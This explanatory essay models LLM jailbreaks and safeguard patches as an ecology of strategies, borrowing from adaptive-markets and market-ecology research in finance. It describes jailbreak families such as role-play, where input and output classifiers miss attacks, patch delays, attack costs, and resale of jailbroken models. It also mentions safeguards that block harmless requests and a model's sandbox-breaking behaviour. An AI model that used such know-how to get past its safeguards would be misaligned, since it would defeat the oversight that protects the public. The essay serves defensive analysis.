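# Jailbreaks and defences as an ecology of adapting strategies

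## Jailbreaks, safeguards and patches

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and writes replies to what users type. Some of what it learns could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a weapon. Companies that offer these models to the public therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Users have been finding jailbreaks since the first popular chatbots appeared in late 2022. Developers respond with patches, which are changes to the model or the software around it that block a known jailbreak. The people who look for jailbreaks include curious amateurs, criminals and "red teamers", testers who attack a system so that its owner can repair it.

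### Kinds of jailbreak

The best-known early jailbreaks, called "Do Anything Now", relied on role-play. The user asked the model to speak as an imaginary character who was free of the usual rules, then put the forbidden question to that character. Users rewrote these prompts many times but kept the same idea. Jailbreaks that share one idea make up an attack family. Role-play is one family, and writing the request in a language that is rare in the training data is another.

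*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a malicious prompt into an exploit, the part that fools the model, and a payload, the harmful question. In a "Do Anything Now" prompt, the role-play is the exploit. Anyone could copy the role-play and add their own question. A public website, JailbreakChat, made copying easy by collecting such prompts during 2023, and its members voted them up or down according to whether they worked.

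*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific information. "Do Anything Now" is one of its examples. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour. The difference matters because most seriously harmful projects take many steps, and a person without training, who cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, needs a method that works on question after question. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about attack testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe and contrasts it with the one-off toxic reply that people post on social media.

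### What each safeguard has to go on

Developers expect every safeguard to fail sometimes, so they use several at once. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence in depth. The layers use different information, and this largely determines which jailbreaks each can catch.

Refusal training changes the model itself. In the most common method, people rate the model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of reply they rated well, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. When it answers, though, a model normally has only the conversation to go on, and the attacker wrote half of it. If a user claims to be a nurse or a security engineer, the model has no independent way to check.

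Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller, that score prompts and replies for signs of harm. An input classifier reads the prompt. An output classifier reads the reply as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. The system that Sharma and colleagues built at the AI company Anthropic used both. The input classifier could miss a harmful request scattered through innocent material, and the output classifier could miss a harmful reply in coded language because it did not see the prompt. To address these weaknesses, Anthropic built an "exchange" classifier, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), that reads the reply together with the prompt. Red teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one. The newer rate is roughly half the older one, although two cases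 are few to base a rate on, and the two systems were guarding different models.

Reading everything twice takes a lot of computation, and the exchange classifier needed about 50% more than the pair of classifiers it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by having a lightweight classifier screen all traffic and pass only the suspicious part, about a tenth, to a better one. In their final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers of the same general type, which can interrupt an unsafe answer midway.

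Monitoring covers a longer stretch of time than a classifier that judges each exchange separately, so it can help find attacks that divide a harmful task into many requests, none of which the classifier would flag. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find such attacks. Some business customers do not want an AI company to hold their data at all. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic had built a tool for these customers that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. Much monitoring happens after the user already has the answer, though the company may still suspend the account.

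Limits on access rely on evidence of who the user is, which no conversation contains. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. Developers can also use information about users to tighten safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes a more cautious refusal boundary for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

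### Success rates and false positives

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. In early 2025 Anthropic ran a set of jailbreak prompts against a Claude model with and without classifiers. The classifiers lowered the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The prompts were fixed in advance, so the test did not measure how often a person who studied each refusal and tried again would succeed.

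Attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can keep trying. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, a related attack that feeds a model hostile instructions, often hidden in a document or web page. The success rate also depends on what counts as an answer. Cunningham and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it earned at least half the marks that an unguarded model's reply would earn on a checklist of technical details. Some such threshold is necessary because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse, so an attack may have a high success rate and still be of little use to the attacker. In their tests, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions when asked normally, but 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another.

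A defender also has to track false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer picks the threshold at which blocking starts. Lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more students, doctors and programmers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably innocent. Many jailbreaks unlock only requests in this margin, and the company treats those jailbreaks as minor. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to a less capable model, so the user may still get an answer.

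Any one classifier can catch more attacks only by refusing more harmless requests, but a better classifier can improve on both counts. Sharma and colleagues reported that their system added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05%, and it was also the hardest to break of those they tested. Wider coverage raises the rate again. Fable 5's safeguards covered most of biology and much of cybersecurity, and Anthropic expected them to block many more harmless requests than its earlier models' safeguards did. At launch, it said they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, including justified blocks. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 had blocked about 55% fewer requests in early tests than the previous version.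 Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before.

### Two ways to patch

Once developers know about a jailbreak, they can retrain the model to refuse it, so that the defence does not depend on an outside filter. But retraining a leading model is expensive and slow, so, Piet and colleagues observe, the refusal training of models in public use often lags the latest attacks by months or more. Training on new examples can also disrupt existing behaviour. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure that they had not started working again.

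The other way is to update a classifier and leave the model unchanged. In Anthropic's design, the classifier learns from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Staff amend the list, a language model generates new training examples from it, and the company retrains only the small classifier. Piet and colleagues retrained their experimental detector every week.

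Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government, having learned of their report, placed export controls on it. Anthropic then withdrew the model from all users. By June 30 the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but produced more false positives in ordinary coding work. The patch delay, the time from a jailbreak's first use to the patch that blocks it, was about three weeks at most, and the model was offline for most of that time. The patch was made in haste, and the jailbreak was fairly mild, since Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

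Some classifier updates take longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of rewriting, expert comment and retraining, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. New models have also been arriving faster. OpenAI published its safety reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks apart, so the gap between the two kinds of patch may be narrower than it was when Piet and colleagues wrote. Some jailbreaks resist both kinds of patch. Anthropic allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and would take a long time to fix. A jailbreak that its users keep secret also goes unpatched, however fast the developer can work.

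All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone can download them. The developer can release a corrected version later, but it cannot change the copies people already have, and nobody has to replace them. A downloaded copy also comes without the classifiers, monitoring and checks on users, unless whoever runs it adds them. The effects of refusal training are in the weights, but Davies points out that attackers who can alter the weights can remove the guardrails altogether. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

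### Selection, in plain words

Attack families spread, decline and give way to others, so they can be compared to living populations using a few terms from biology. Suppose a lawn holds 100 weeds, of which 80 grow tall and 20 stay close to the ground. This difference in height is called variation. A mower kills half of the tall weeds and none of the low ones, and this unequal survival is called selection. Low weeds now make up 20 of the remaining 60, so their fraction of the weeds, called their population share, has risen from a fifth to a third even though no new ones have grown. If the survivors pass their height on to their seedlings, next year's weeds will start from the new proportions.

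Jailbreaks vary because users reword old prompts or think of new ones. Patches block some of these variants, and users spread the successful ones by copying them. This resembles natural selection, except that people design jailbreaks with a particular safeguard in mind, and developers change their safeguards in response. The population share of an attack family is the fraction of all jailbreak attempts that belong to it at a given time. Role-play could lose share even while the number of role-play prompts grew, if other families grew faster.

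Competitors in financial markets also learn from one another. A profitable trading strategy attracts imitators, and it tends to stop making money as more traders use it. The economist Andrew Lo built the adaptive markets hypothesis around such cycles of learning, copying and failure. Several researchers have tracked how long jailbreaks last, but no published study appears to have fitted a model of this kind to such data, so it is not known whether attacks rise and decay as trading strategies do. If they do, attackers and defenders might eventually reach a point where neither would gain much by changing methods, or they might keep cycling through methods indefinitely. In either case, a developer has to know what kind of defence it could sustain, because each new patch takes work and may block more harmless requests.

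## How trading strategies rise and decay

### From efficient to adaptive markets

A trading strategy is a rule for deciding what to buy and sell, and when. It makes money if it can identify prices that are too high or too low. According to the efficient markets hypothesis, long the dominant view in academic finance, such prices should be very hard to find. Suppose a company announces good news that makes its shares worth $11, but they still trade at $10. Anyone who has read the news can profit by buying, and the buying pushes the price up to $11. With thousands of people watching for such chances, prices should always reflect the available information, and nobody should be able to make unusual profits by using it.

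Economists have objected to the efficient-market hypothesis on two grounds. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices left no profit to be made, nobody would pay for the research that keeps them accurate. Behavioural economists found that investors are prone to overconfidence, overreaction and other habits that a rational trader would avoid. Lo (2004), in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, proposed that ideas from evolution could reconcile the efficient and behavioural views. Lo developed the proposal in a 2017 book, *Adaptive Markets*.

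Lo reduced the idea to five premises in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, an interview with Jaye (2017) about the book. People act in their own interest, as supporters of efficient markets also assume. They make mistakes, which behavioural economists had documented at length. They then learn from those mistakes, adapt and innovate. Here Lo drew on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", or settling for a choice that is good enough. An investor who cannot work out the best strategy uses a rule of thumb, keeps it while it works and changes it when it stops working. A habit such as fear of loss may therefore help people in one environment and cost them money in another.

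The fourth premise is that natural selection acts on investors, firms and markets. A fund that loses too much money closes, and less money then follows its strategy. Finally, Lo holds that this evolutionary process determines how markets behave. If so, predicting prices requires knowing who is trading, how much money they have and what rules they follow. Lo would start as an ecologist would in a rainforest, by listing the "species" (pension funds, hedge funds, banks and so on) and measuring the size and growth of each.

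On the efficient markets view, an investor should divide savings between shares and bonds according to age, income and tolerance for risk, without trying to guess when shares will do well. Lo expects the reward for holding shares to change as conditions and the population of investors change, so he would adjust the split over time. He also expects markets to be more efficient in some periods than in others, and a strategy that works in one period may fail in the next. Under strict efficiency, no strategy based on public information should have good periods except by luck or as a reward for taking risk.

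Lo calls the efficient markets hypothesis incomplete rather than wrong. That makes his own hypothesis hard to refute, because it allows a market to be efficient in some years and inefficient in others, in any order. Testing it requires measuring the populations of traders and predicting prices from them, but Lo told Jaye that no central repository collects the necessary data. He also said that finance academics were sceptical because he had not put the theory in mathematical form. *The adaptive markets hypothesis* (Lo and Zhang, 2024) has since supplied mathematical foundations, using models in which natural selection alone produces familiar kinds of economic behaviour. These models mainly concern where investors' behaviour comes from. Market ecology, a separate line of work, deals more directly with how a strategy makes money and then stops.

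### How a strategy uses up its own profits

Market ecology treats trading strategies as species and the money invested in each as its population. J. Doyne Farmer worked out the basic equations in *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, starting from the fact that buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down. In his model, the size of the price change depends on the size of the order divided by the market's liquidity, λ. If λ is $100 million, an order to buy $1 million of shares raises the price by about 1%.

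A profitable strategy attracts money because its users reinvest part of what they earn and outside investors who see the results add funds. As the money grows, so do the orders, and larger orders move the price further before traders finish filling them. The strategy's users then pay more when they buy and receive less when they sell. Farmer shows that the gains from other traders' predictable behaviour grow in proportion to the money invested, while the cost of moving the price grows with the square of that amount. The return on each dollar therefore falls steadily, and total profit rises to a peak and then declines. Farmer calls the amount of money at the peak the strategy's carrying capacity, a term biologists use for the largest population an environment can support.

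The simplest case is a single predictable price rise. If the price will rise by a fraction π on a known day, and a trader puts in an amount c the day before and takes it out on the day, then

profit = c × (π − c/λ),

provided that nobody else reacts to the trader's orders. Take a rise of 2% and a liquidity of $100 million, figures invented for illustration. A trader who buys $1 million of shares raises the price by 1% and so pays 1% more for them. Selling them the next day pushes the price back down by the same amount, so the trader sells at about the price the shares would have reached anyway. Half of the 2% is left.

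| Money in the trade | Price impact | Return left | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | $7,500 |
| $1 million | 1% | 1% | $10,000 |
| $1.5 million | 1.5% | 0.5% | $7,500 |
| $2 million | 2% | 0% | $0 |

The carrying capacity here is $1 million. A trader who understood this would stop there, leaving a predictable 1% price rise, while one who kept reinvesting would go on to $2 million, eliminating both the pattern and the profit. Farmer doubted that real traders could stop at the right point, because in his experience even the best had trouble estimating their own effect on prices and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

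Now suppose a second trader discovers the same pattern and also puts in $1 million. The total is now $2 million and both earn nothing, even though the first trader hasn't changed anything. This fall in a strategy's return as more people use it is called crowding. The two could limit themselves to $500,000 each and share the $10,000, but either could earn more by investing slightly more. If nine traders each chose the most profitable amount given what the others invested, they would invest a total of $1.8 million and earn a 0.2% return. As the number of traders grows, the return approaches zero.

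Copying sometimes helps the person copied. Farmer notes that a trader who buys first and then persuades others to buy gains because their purchases raise the value of shares the trader already holds. Crowding occurs when people with the same strategy try to make the same trades at the same time.

A trading strategy's profits can also come from other strategies whose trades are predictable, from dividends, or from people who trade for reasons other than profit, perhaps because they need cash or want to reduce a risk. In Farmer's model, traders who bet on the direction of prices lose money as a group, because their own orders move prices against them. Without new money from dividends or from people who aren't trading for profit, their capital would shrink to nothing.

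Farmer concluded that markets take years to decades to eliminate a profitable pattern. An investor must first watch a strategy long enough to be reasonably sure that its success is not luck. This takes about four years if the strategy's average yearly return equals the usual variation in its yearly returns, a ratio traders consider good. Then the money has to grow. A fund that earns 25% a year and reinvests everything needs about 10 years to become 10 times as large. Meanwhile, new strategies and changes in the economy create other profitable patterns.

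### Three strategies in one market

In a market with several strategies, the return on each depends on how much money the others have. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020) studied this in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, using a simulated market with one stock and one bond. Value investors estimate the stock's worth from its past dividends and buy when the price is below that estimate. Trend followers buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling. Noise traders buy and sell largely at random, with a slight preference for buying when the stock is cheap. Each day the program finds the price at which demand for shares equals supply.

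Scholl and colleagues first measured each group's average return while holding the groups' wealth fixed, and repeated this for many mixtures. Value investors and trend followers both earned less as their own group grew. Value investors earned much more when noise traders had more money, because random trades push the price away from value and give value investors errors to correct. With about 43% of the wealth in noise trading, 34% in value investing and 23% in trend following, all three groups earned 2.05% a year, so no group had an advantage worth switching for. That return was almost exactly the same as from buying and holding the stock.

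Near this balance, some strategies became crowded much more easily than others. When a group's share of the market's wealth rose by one percentage point, its yearly return fell by about 0.19 percentage points for trend followers, 0.11 for value investors and only 0.01 for noise traders. The relationships between strategies also changed with the mixture. At the balance, each group gained when either of the others grew, because any departure from it created errors to exploit. When value investors held 55% of the wealth, trend followers were their predators in the ecological sense, because growth in trend following reduced value investors' returns while growth in value investing still helped trend followers.

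When each group then reinvested its gains and losses, wealth averaged over many runs moved toward the balance from most starting points. But wealth shares in individual runs fluctuated widely, mainly because of luck, and were often more than 20% away from the balance after 200 simulated years. An investor might need 400 years of results to distinguish a strategy that is slightly better than the market from one that has merely been lucky. Moving money to successful strategies faster did not help much, because it went to lucky strategies as readily as good ones.

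This wandering produced mispricing, the gap between the stock's price and its underlying value. Value investors pull the price toward value, while trend followers extend existing price movements. After a series of losses, value investors had less money to correct errors, and if trend followers were rich at the time, the price became unstable. In one 200-year run, the division of wealth between the groups accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. The mix of strategies caused the mispricing and instability without any special news about the company.

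These percentages come from a simulation that Scholl and colleagues call a toy model. It has only three strategies, none of which ever changes, so it cannot show what happens when someone invents a fourth. Later work has added more kinds of investor, including index funds and households, but the early version described in *Towards Evology* (Vié and Farmer, 2023) still produced unrealistically high share prices. Direct observation is rare because it requires records of who traded with whom, which few researchers can get.

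### What happens after publication

Researchers can still observe some of the effects of crowding if they know when a strategy became widely known. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used the date an academic journal published the strategy. They collected 97 company characteristics that 80 studies had linked to later share returns, including momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to continue doing well. For most of these predictors, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best prospects and sold short the fifth with the worst, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.

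The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month during the periods that the original studies covered. Compared with those periods, returns were 26% lower between the end of the study period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The data ran to 2013, an average of 13 years after publication.

The fall before publication could be due to data mining. If researchers test hundreds of characteristics, some will appear to predict returns by chance, and journals are more likely to publish these than the failures. The chance results then disappear in new data. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall as the most that data mining could explain, because some investors probably read drafts of the papers and began trading early. They attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the strategies from publication.

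Several details support their reading. Returns fell by a similar amount after they removed effects common to all the predictors in a given month, such as a general fall in trading costs. The predictors with the highest original returns lost the most, as one would expect if these attracted the most money. Portfolios of shares that are risky or expensive to trade kept more of their returns. Trading volume in the relevant shares also rose after publication. If the returns had been only a reward for bearing risk, publication should have made no difference, since investors would have had no reason to change what they held.

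Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, repeated the exercise with 241 predictors in 39 countries between 1980 and 2015. Their American results were close to the earlier ones, with a fall of 62% after publication when they gave each share equal weight. But they found no reliable fall in any of the other 38 countries. A simple account of crowding does not easily explain this, because investors everywhere could read the same journals. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to investment separate the markets. When they looked only at large companies' shares, or at predictors that had been about equally profitable in America and abroad, some tests showed a fall in the major foreign markets, though usually a smaller one.

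Jacobs and Müller also conclude that most of these predictors reflected real errors in prices, not flukes of data mining, and that traders who exploited those errors caused most of the American decline. Researchers had discovered most of the predictors in American data, so a predictor that was only a fluke should have earned nothing abroad. But even in later periods, the predictors earned about two thirds as much in the major foreign markets as they had in the original American samples.

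Other researchers attribute the decay to data mining. Jacobs and Müller cite a study by Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts of 36 predictors based on company accounts. Returns on these, adjusted for market risk, were about 60% lower both before and after the original sample period than during it. Trading on published research cannot explain the lower returns before the sample period, so Linnainmaa and Roberts blame data mining. Another study cited by Jacobs and Müller, by Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann, estimated that this bias accounted for only 12% of the original return. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper from the investment firm CFM, reports that strategies published more recently have decayed more. This could mean that traders now respond faster or that researchers now search harder for patterns, but most of the other characteristics that predicted decay pointed to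 data mining.

Data mining and crowding can both contribute to the decay, and the studies disagree mainly about how much each matters. Data mining alone does not easily explain why returns fell again at publication, or why shares that are expensive to trade kept more of their returns. A fluke should also vanish as soon as the original sample ends, but McLean and Pontiff found almost no fall in the first 12 months, though an estimate for so short a period is imprecise. Crowding, however, cannot explain why returns were weak before anyone had published. The foreign results suggest that crowding requires both knowledge of a strategy and investors who can put enough money into it.

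### August 2007

McLean and Pontiff also found that once a journal had published a predictor, the returns on its portfolio moved more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of unpublished ones. One likely reason is that the same investors were trading on all the published predictors. Such investors can lose money together, even if each believes it has spread its risks.

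This happened to many quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares by computer, in the second week of August 2007. Funds that had been steadily profitable suffered very large losses within a few days, although the stock market did not crash. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo did not have the funds' trading records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. It lost almost 7% between Tuesday and Thursday, then gained nearly 6% on Friday. Funds that borrowed to enlarge their trades would have lost several times as much.

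Khandani and Lo argue that the losses began when at least one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry, possibly to raise cash after losses elsewhere. The fund's sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and when it bought back shares it had sold short, it raised the prices of shares those funds were betting against. The other funds lost money on both sides, and some had to reduce their positions to satisfy lenders or internal risk limits, which moved prices further in the same direction. The quick recovery supports this account, since a fall caused by bad news about the companies would not be expected to reverse. However, the evidence is indirect and does not identify the fund that sold first.

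Crowding had also made the funds more fragile in the preceding years. The simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day before trading costs in 1995, but only 0.13% in 2007. To keep up its results as returns fell, a fund had to borrow more, and a fund with large debts has to sell after a smaller loss. The strategy's slow decline therefore contributed to its sudden failure. Average returns would have shown the decline but given little warning of how many funds might have to sell at once.

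### Decay, cycles and irregular change

"Rising and decaying" can describe three patterns, and people often don't say which they mean. In one-way decay, a strategy's return falls after its discovery and stays lower. In a repeated cycle, the fall drives users away, the opportunity recovers while they are gone, and the strategy becomes profitable again, as hares recover when there are few foxes. If this continued, the peaks would come at fairly regular intervals. In irregular waxing and waning, returns also recover, but the timing depends on accidents, outside conditions and which other strategies are popular.

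The best evidence for decay comes from published predictors of American stock returns, and even there the decay is partial. About two fifths of the original return remains on average, and McLean and Pontiff could rule out a complete disappearance. The decay was also uneven. Monthly returns were more than 0.4 percentage points below their original level in the third and fourth years after publication, about 0.2 points below in the fifth year, and about 0.34 points below afterwards, though McLean and Pontiff warn against reading too much into single years. An average over 97 predictors can also hide exceptions. They cite Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman, who published a well-known paper on momentum in 1993 and later found that momentum returns had increased since then.

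The case for regular cycles is mostly theoretical. Farmer's equations for the flow of money are equivalent to the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists first used to explain why populations of predators and prey rise and fall. Depending on their parameters, these equations can settle at a fixed point, repeat a cycle or fluctuate chaotically. Scholl and colleagues found that the simple version described their simulated market poorly, because the effect of one strategy on another changed so much with the mix of strategies. They left open whether such cycles exist in real markets. The collapse and rebound of August 2007 took a single week, and one such episode is not enough to establish a regular cycle.

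Lo's hypothesis predicts that strategies wax and wane irregularly, and they did so in the simulated market once luck affected the results. There is less evidence from real markets. McLean and Pontiff found that predictors that had done well over the past month or year tended to keep doing well. This suggests that returns drift up and down over time, but it does not show that strategies revive after a long decline.

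The evidence therefore best supports a partial and uneven decay of trading strategies in American shares, with irregular movements around it whose causes remain uncertain. It gives little support to regular cycles, and outside the United States it does not reliably show any decay. The difference matters for jailbreaks because a developer can mostly forget an attack that has stopped working if decay runs one way, but has to keep testing for it if old attacks can revive. A few months of falling success rates would fit one-way decay, irregular movements and regular cycles alike. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to follow the same attacks long after their decline and record how many people were still trying them.

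## What stands for capital, price and profit in jailbreaking

### Matching the terms

In jailbreaking, the number of people trying an attack corresponds most closely to the money invested in a trading strategy. Most other terms in market ecology, which Farmer based on a comparison with biology, also have counterparts in jailbreaking.

| In a market | In jailbreaking | What a researcher could measure |
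|---|---|---|
| Trading strategy | Attack family, such as role-play | Prompts that share one idea |
| Capital invested in the strategy | The family's share of all jailbreak attempts | Attempts per day, from a developer's records |
| Profit | Working access to answers the model would otherwise refuse | Successful answers and how useful they are |
| Price movement that erodes the return | Detection followed by a patch | Days from first use to the patch |
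| Creation of a new strategy | Discovery of a new or reworked jailbreak | Time or money spent on the search |

Farmer noted that biology has no obvious counterpart to prices, which spread almost instantly in financial markets. Jailbreaking doesn't have one either. An attacker has to try a jailbreak, or ask someone who has, to learn whether it still works, so people may keep copying a prompt after developers have blocked it.

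A jailbreak family's share of attempts is hard to measure. Only the developer sees all the traffic to a model, and it can count only the attempts it recognises as jailbreaks, so a family that the safeguards missed completely would seem to have no users. Public collections contain the prompts people chose to publish, with little evidence of how often anyone used them. A study would also need the total number of attempts, because a developer's chance of noticing an attack depends on how many people are using it rather than on its share of attempts.

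In *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, Raj and Deb (2026) propose a related translation from research on war games. They treat jailbreaks and guardrails as two populations that take turns evolving against each other. A jailbreak scores well if it works and is hard to detect, and a guardrail scores well if it blocks harmful answers without refusing many harmless requests. The paper is a proposal without data. It also has no equivalent of the number of people using an attack, which is the quantity that matters most for crowding.

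### What a jailbreak pays

An attacker's return from a jailbreak can be written as

return = v × d − c,

where v is the value of one day's working access, d is the number of days the jailbreak works, and c is the cost of finding it. The formula is an original illustration and not a published result, although computer security has close relatives of it.

Underground prices give a rough figure for v. According to The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, criminals typically charged €60 to €100 a month, or roughly two to four dollars a day, for WormGPT and similar chatbots that answer without restrictions. Some of these products are jailbroken commercial models sold under another name. *Malla* (2024) examined the traffic of one such service, EscapeGPT, and found the name of an OpenAI model and a jailbreak to go with it. The security company Rapid7 reports that FraudGPT, a long-running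 rival, has also moved towards reselling jailbroken commercial models. *Malla* drew on 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, and a typical listing for a malicious AI service included its price. Repeating such a search every few months would show whether the value of access was rising or falling.

Criminals can use open models altered to remove refusals, which limits the price of a jailbreak. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums, along with detailed instructions for building substitutes for WormGPT. Buyers have little reason to pay more for a jailbreak than for an uncensored model that does the job equally well, so a jailbreak of a leading model is worth more only for tasks that uncensored models cannot do. Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse, which lowers their value, but Timm,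 Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, cite recent research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable.

To measure d, a researcher would run the same prompts against the same model at regular intervals and record when they stopped working. If a patch ends the attack, d is the patch delay, which is the time the developer takes to notice the jailbreak plus the time to fix the fault. Some attacks weaken gradually, so the researcher would have to choose a success rate below which the jailbreak no longer counts as working.

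Timm and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, have estimated c in dollars. They collected 67 common jailbreak techniques, combined them at random into 1,000 candidates, and screened these in stages to find any that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain. Finding one cost about $58 on average for the model Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend.

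If access is worth $3 a day, a lone user of the $278 jailbreak would need about 93 days to recover the cost of finding it. Someone who sold access to 100 customers at that price would recover the cost in a day, ignoring other expenses, but the customers would give the developer many more chances to notice the jailbreak.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each use of a jailbreak has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to detection and that a patch then takes a week. With 100 uses a day, the developer notices after 100 days on average and the jailbreak lasts 107 days. With 1,000 uses a day, it lasts 17. A discoverer who uses it 10 times a day gets 1,070 answers in the first case and 170 in the second, so their return falls as others join in, much as a trader's does through crowding. But the total number of successful uses rises from 10,700 to 17,000, because everyone can carry on during the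 week of repairs. In Farmer's market, by contrast, too much money in a strategy reduces even the total profit to nothing. The extra uses during repairs give the developer a reason to patch jailbreaks quickly even when it cannot detect them any sooner.

The most similar published model to the formula describes attacks on ordinary software. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes that an attacker pays a large initial cost to develop an exploit, then earns revenue that shrinks as computer owners install the patch. If the attacker values later income as highly as immediate income, total revenue equals the first day's revenue multiplied by the average time a computer stays unpatched. Subtracting the initial cost gives the same structure as v × d − c. The model implies that attackers will put off developing new exploits while the old ones still bring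 in revenue. Attack records from over a million computers were consistent with this. For about 800 days after a computer was first attacked, a second attack was more likely to use the same vulnerability than a new one.

Jailbreaks are unlikely to last as long on a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because a patch there reaches every user at once. Jailbreakers may also choose attacks with the developer's habits in mind. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) describes a simulated game in which the attacker knows the defender's patching rule before choosing which exploits to develop. The attacker's payoff is again the return over the remaining days minus a one-time cost. Changing the rule can therefore change which exploits are worth developing, and d depends on both the attack and the defender's policy.

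### Where the comparison is weak

A trader who copies a strategy needs money to invest in it, but anyone can copy a jailbreak for free. For the copier, c is close to zero, so even a jailbreak that will last only a day may be worth using. Crowding still happens, but faster. Farmer's estimate that a market takes years to decades to eliminate a pattern depends on how slowly capital grows, and that part of his argument does not apply to jailbreaks. Because anyone can copy a jailbreak, people who discover one have a reason to keep it secret, as good traders do with their strategies. An exact copy may also soon stop working. Timm and colleagues wrote new versions of public jailbreaks because they expected providers to have patched the most widely circulated prompts. Anyone can still use the idea behind a public jailbreak, but adapting it takes some skill and testing.

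Use also affects returns differently in jailbreaking than in trading. A large order moves the price immediately, while a jailbreak may work just as well on its thousandth use as on its first, until the developer notices. The best way to measure the effect of use is by the risk of losing the jailbreak. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) does this for governments that hold secret ways into an enemy's computers. It defines a method's Stealth as the probability that it will still work in the next period if its owner uses it now, and its Persistence as the same probability if the owner holds it back. Suppose a jailbreak has a monthly Persistence of 0.9 and a Stealth of 0.6. It has a 10% chance of failing anyway, perhaps because the developer releases a new model, and use adds another 30 percentage points. Across many jailbreaks, average success would then fall smoothly with use,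 although each one fails suddenly. If Stealth equals Persistence, use doesn't change the risk, and the comparison with crowding fails.

Axelrod and Iliev also worked out when an owner should wait to use a method. In one example, the stakes vary like the roll of a die, and using a method halves its chance of surviving the year. An owner whose method has a Persistence of 0.1 should use it whatever the roll, but one whose method would otherwise last indefinitely should wait for a four or higher. Where the stakes are constant, as they are for criminals who exploit stolen card details, the best policy is to use the method as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Most jailbreakers are probably in a similar position. They also get less warning than traders, who can see returns shrinking and invest less, because a jailbreak may work perfectly until the developer patches it.

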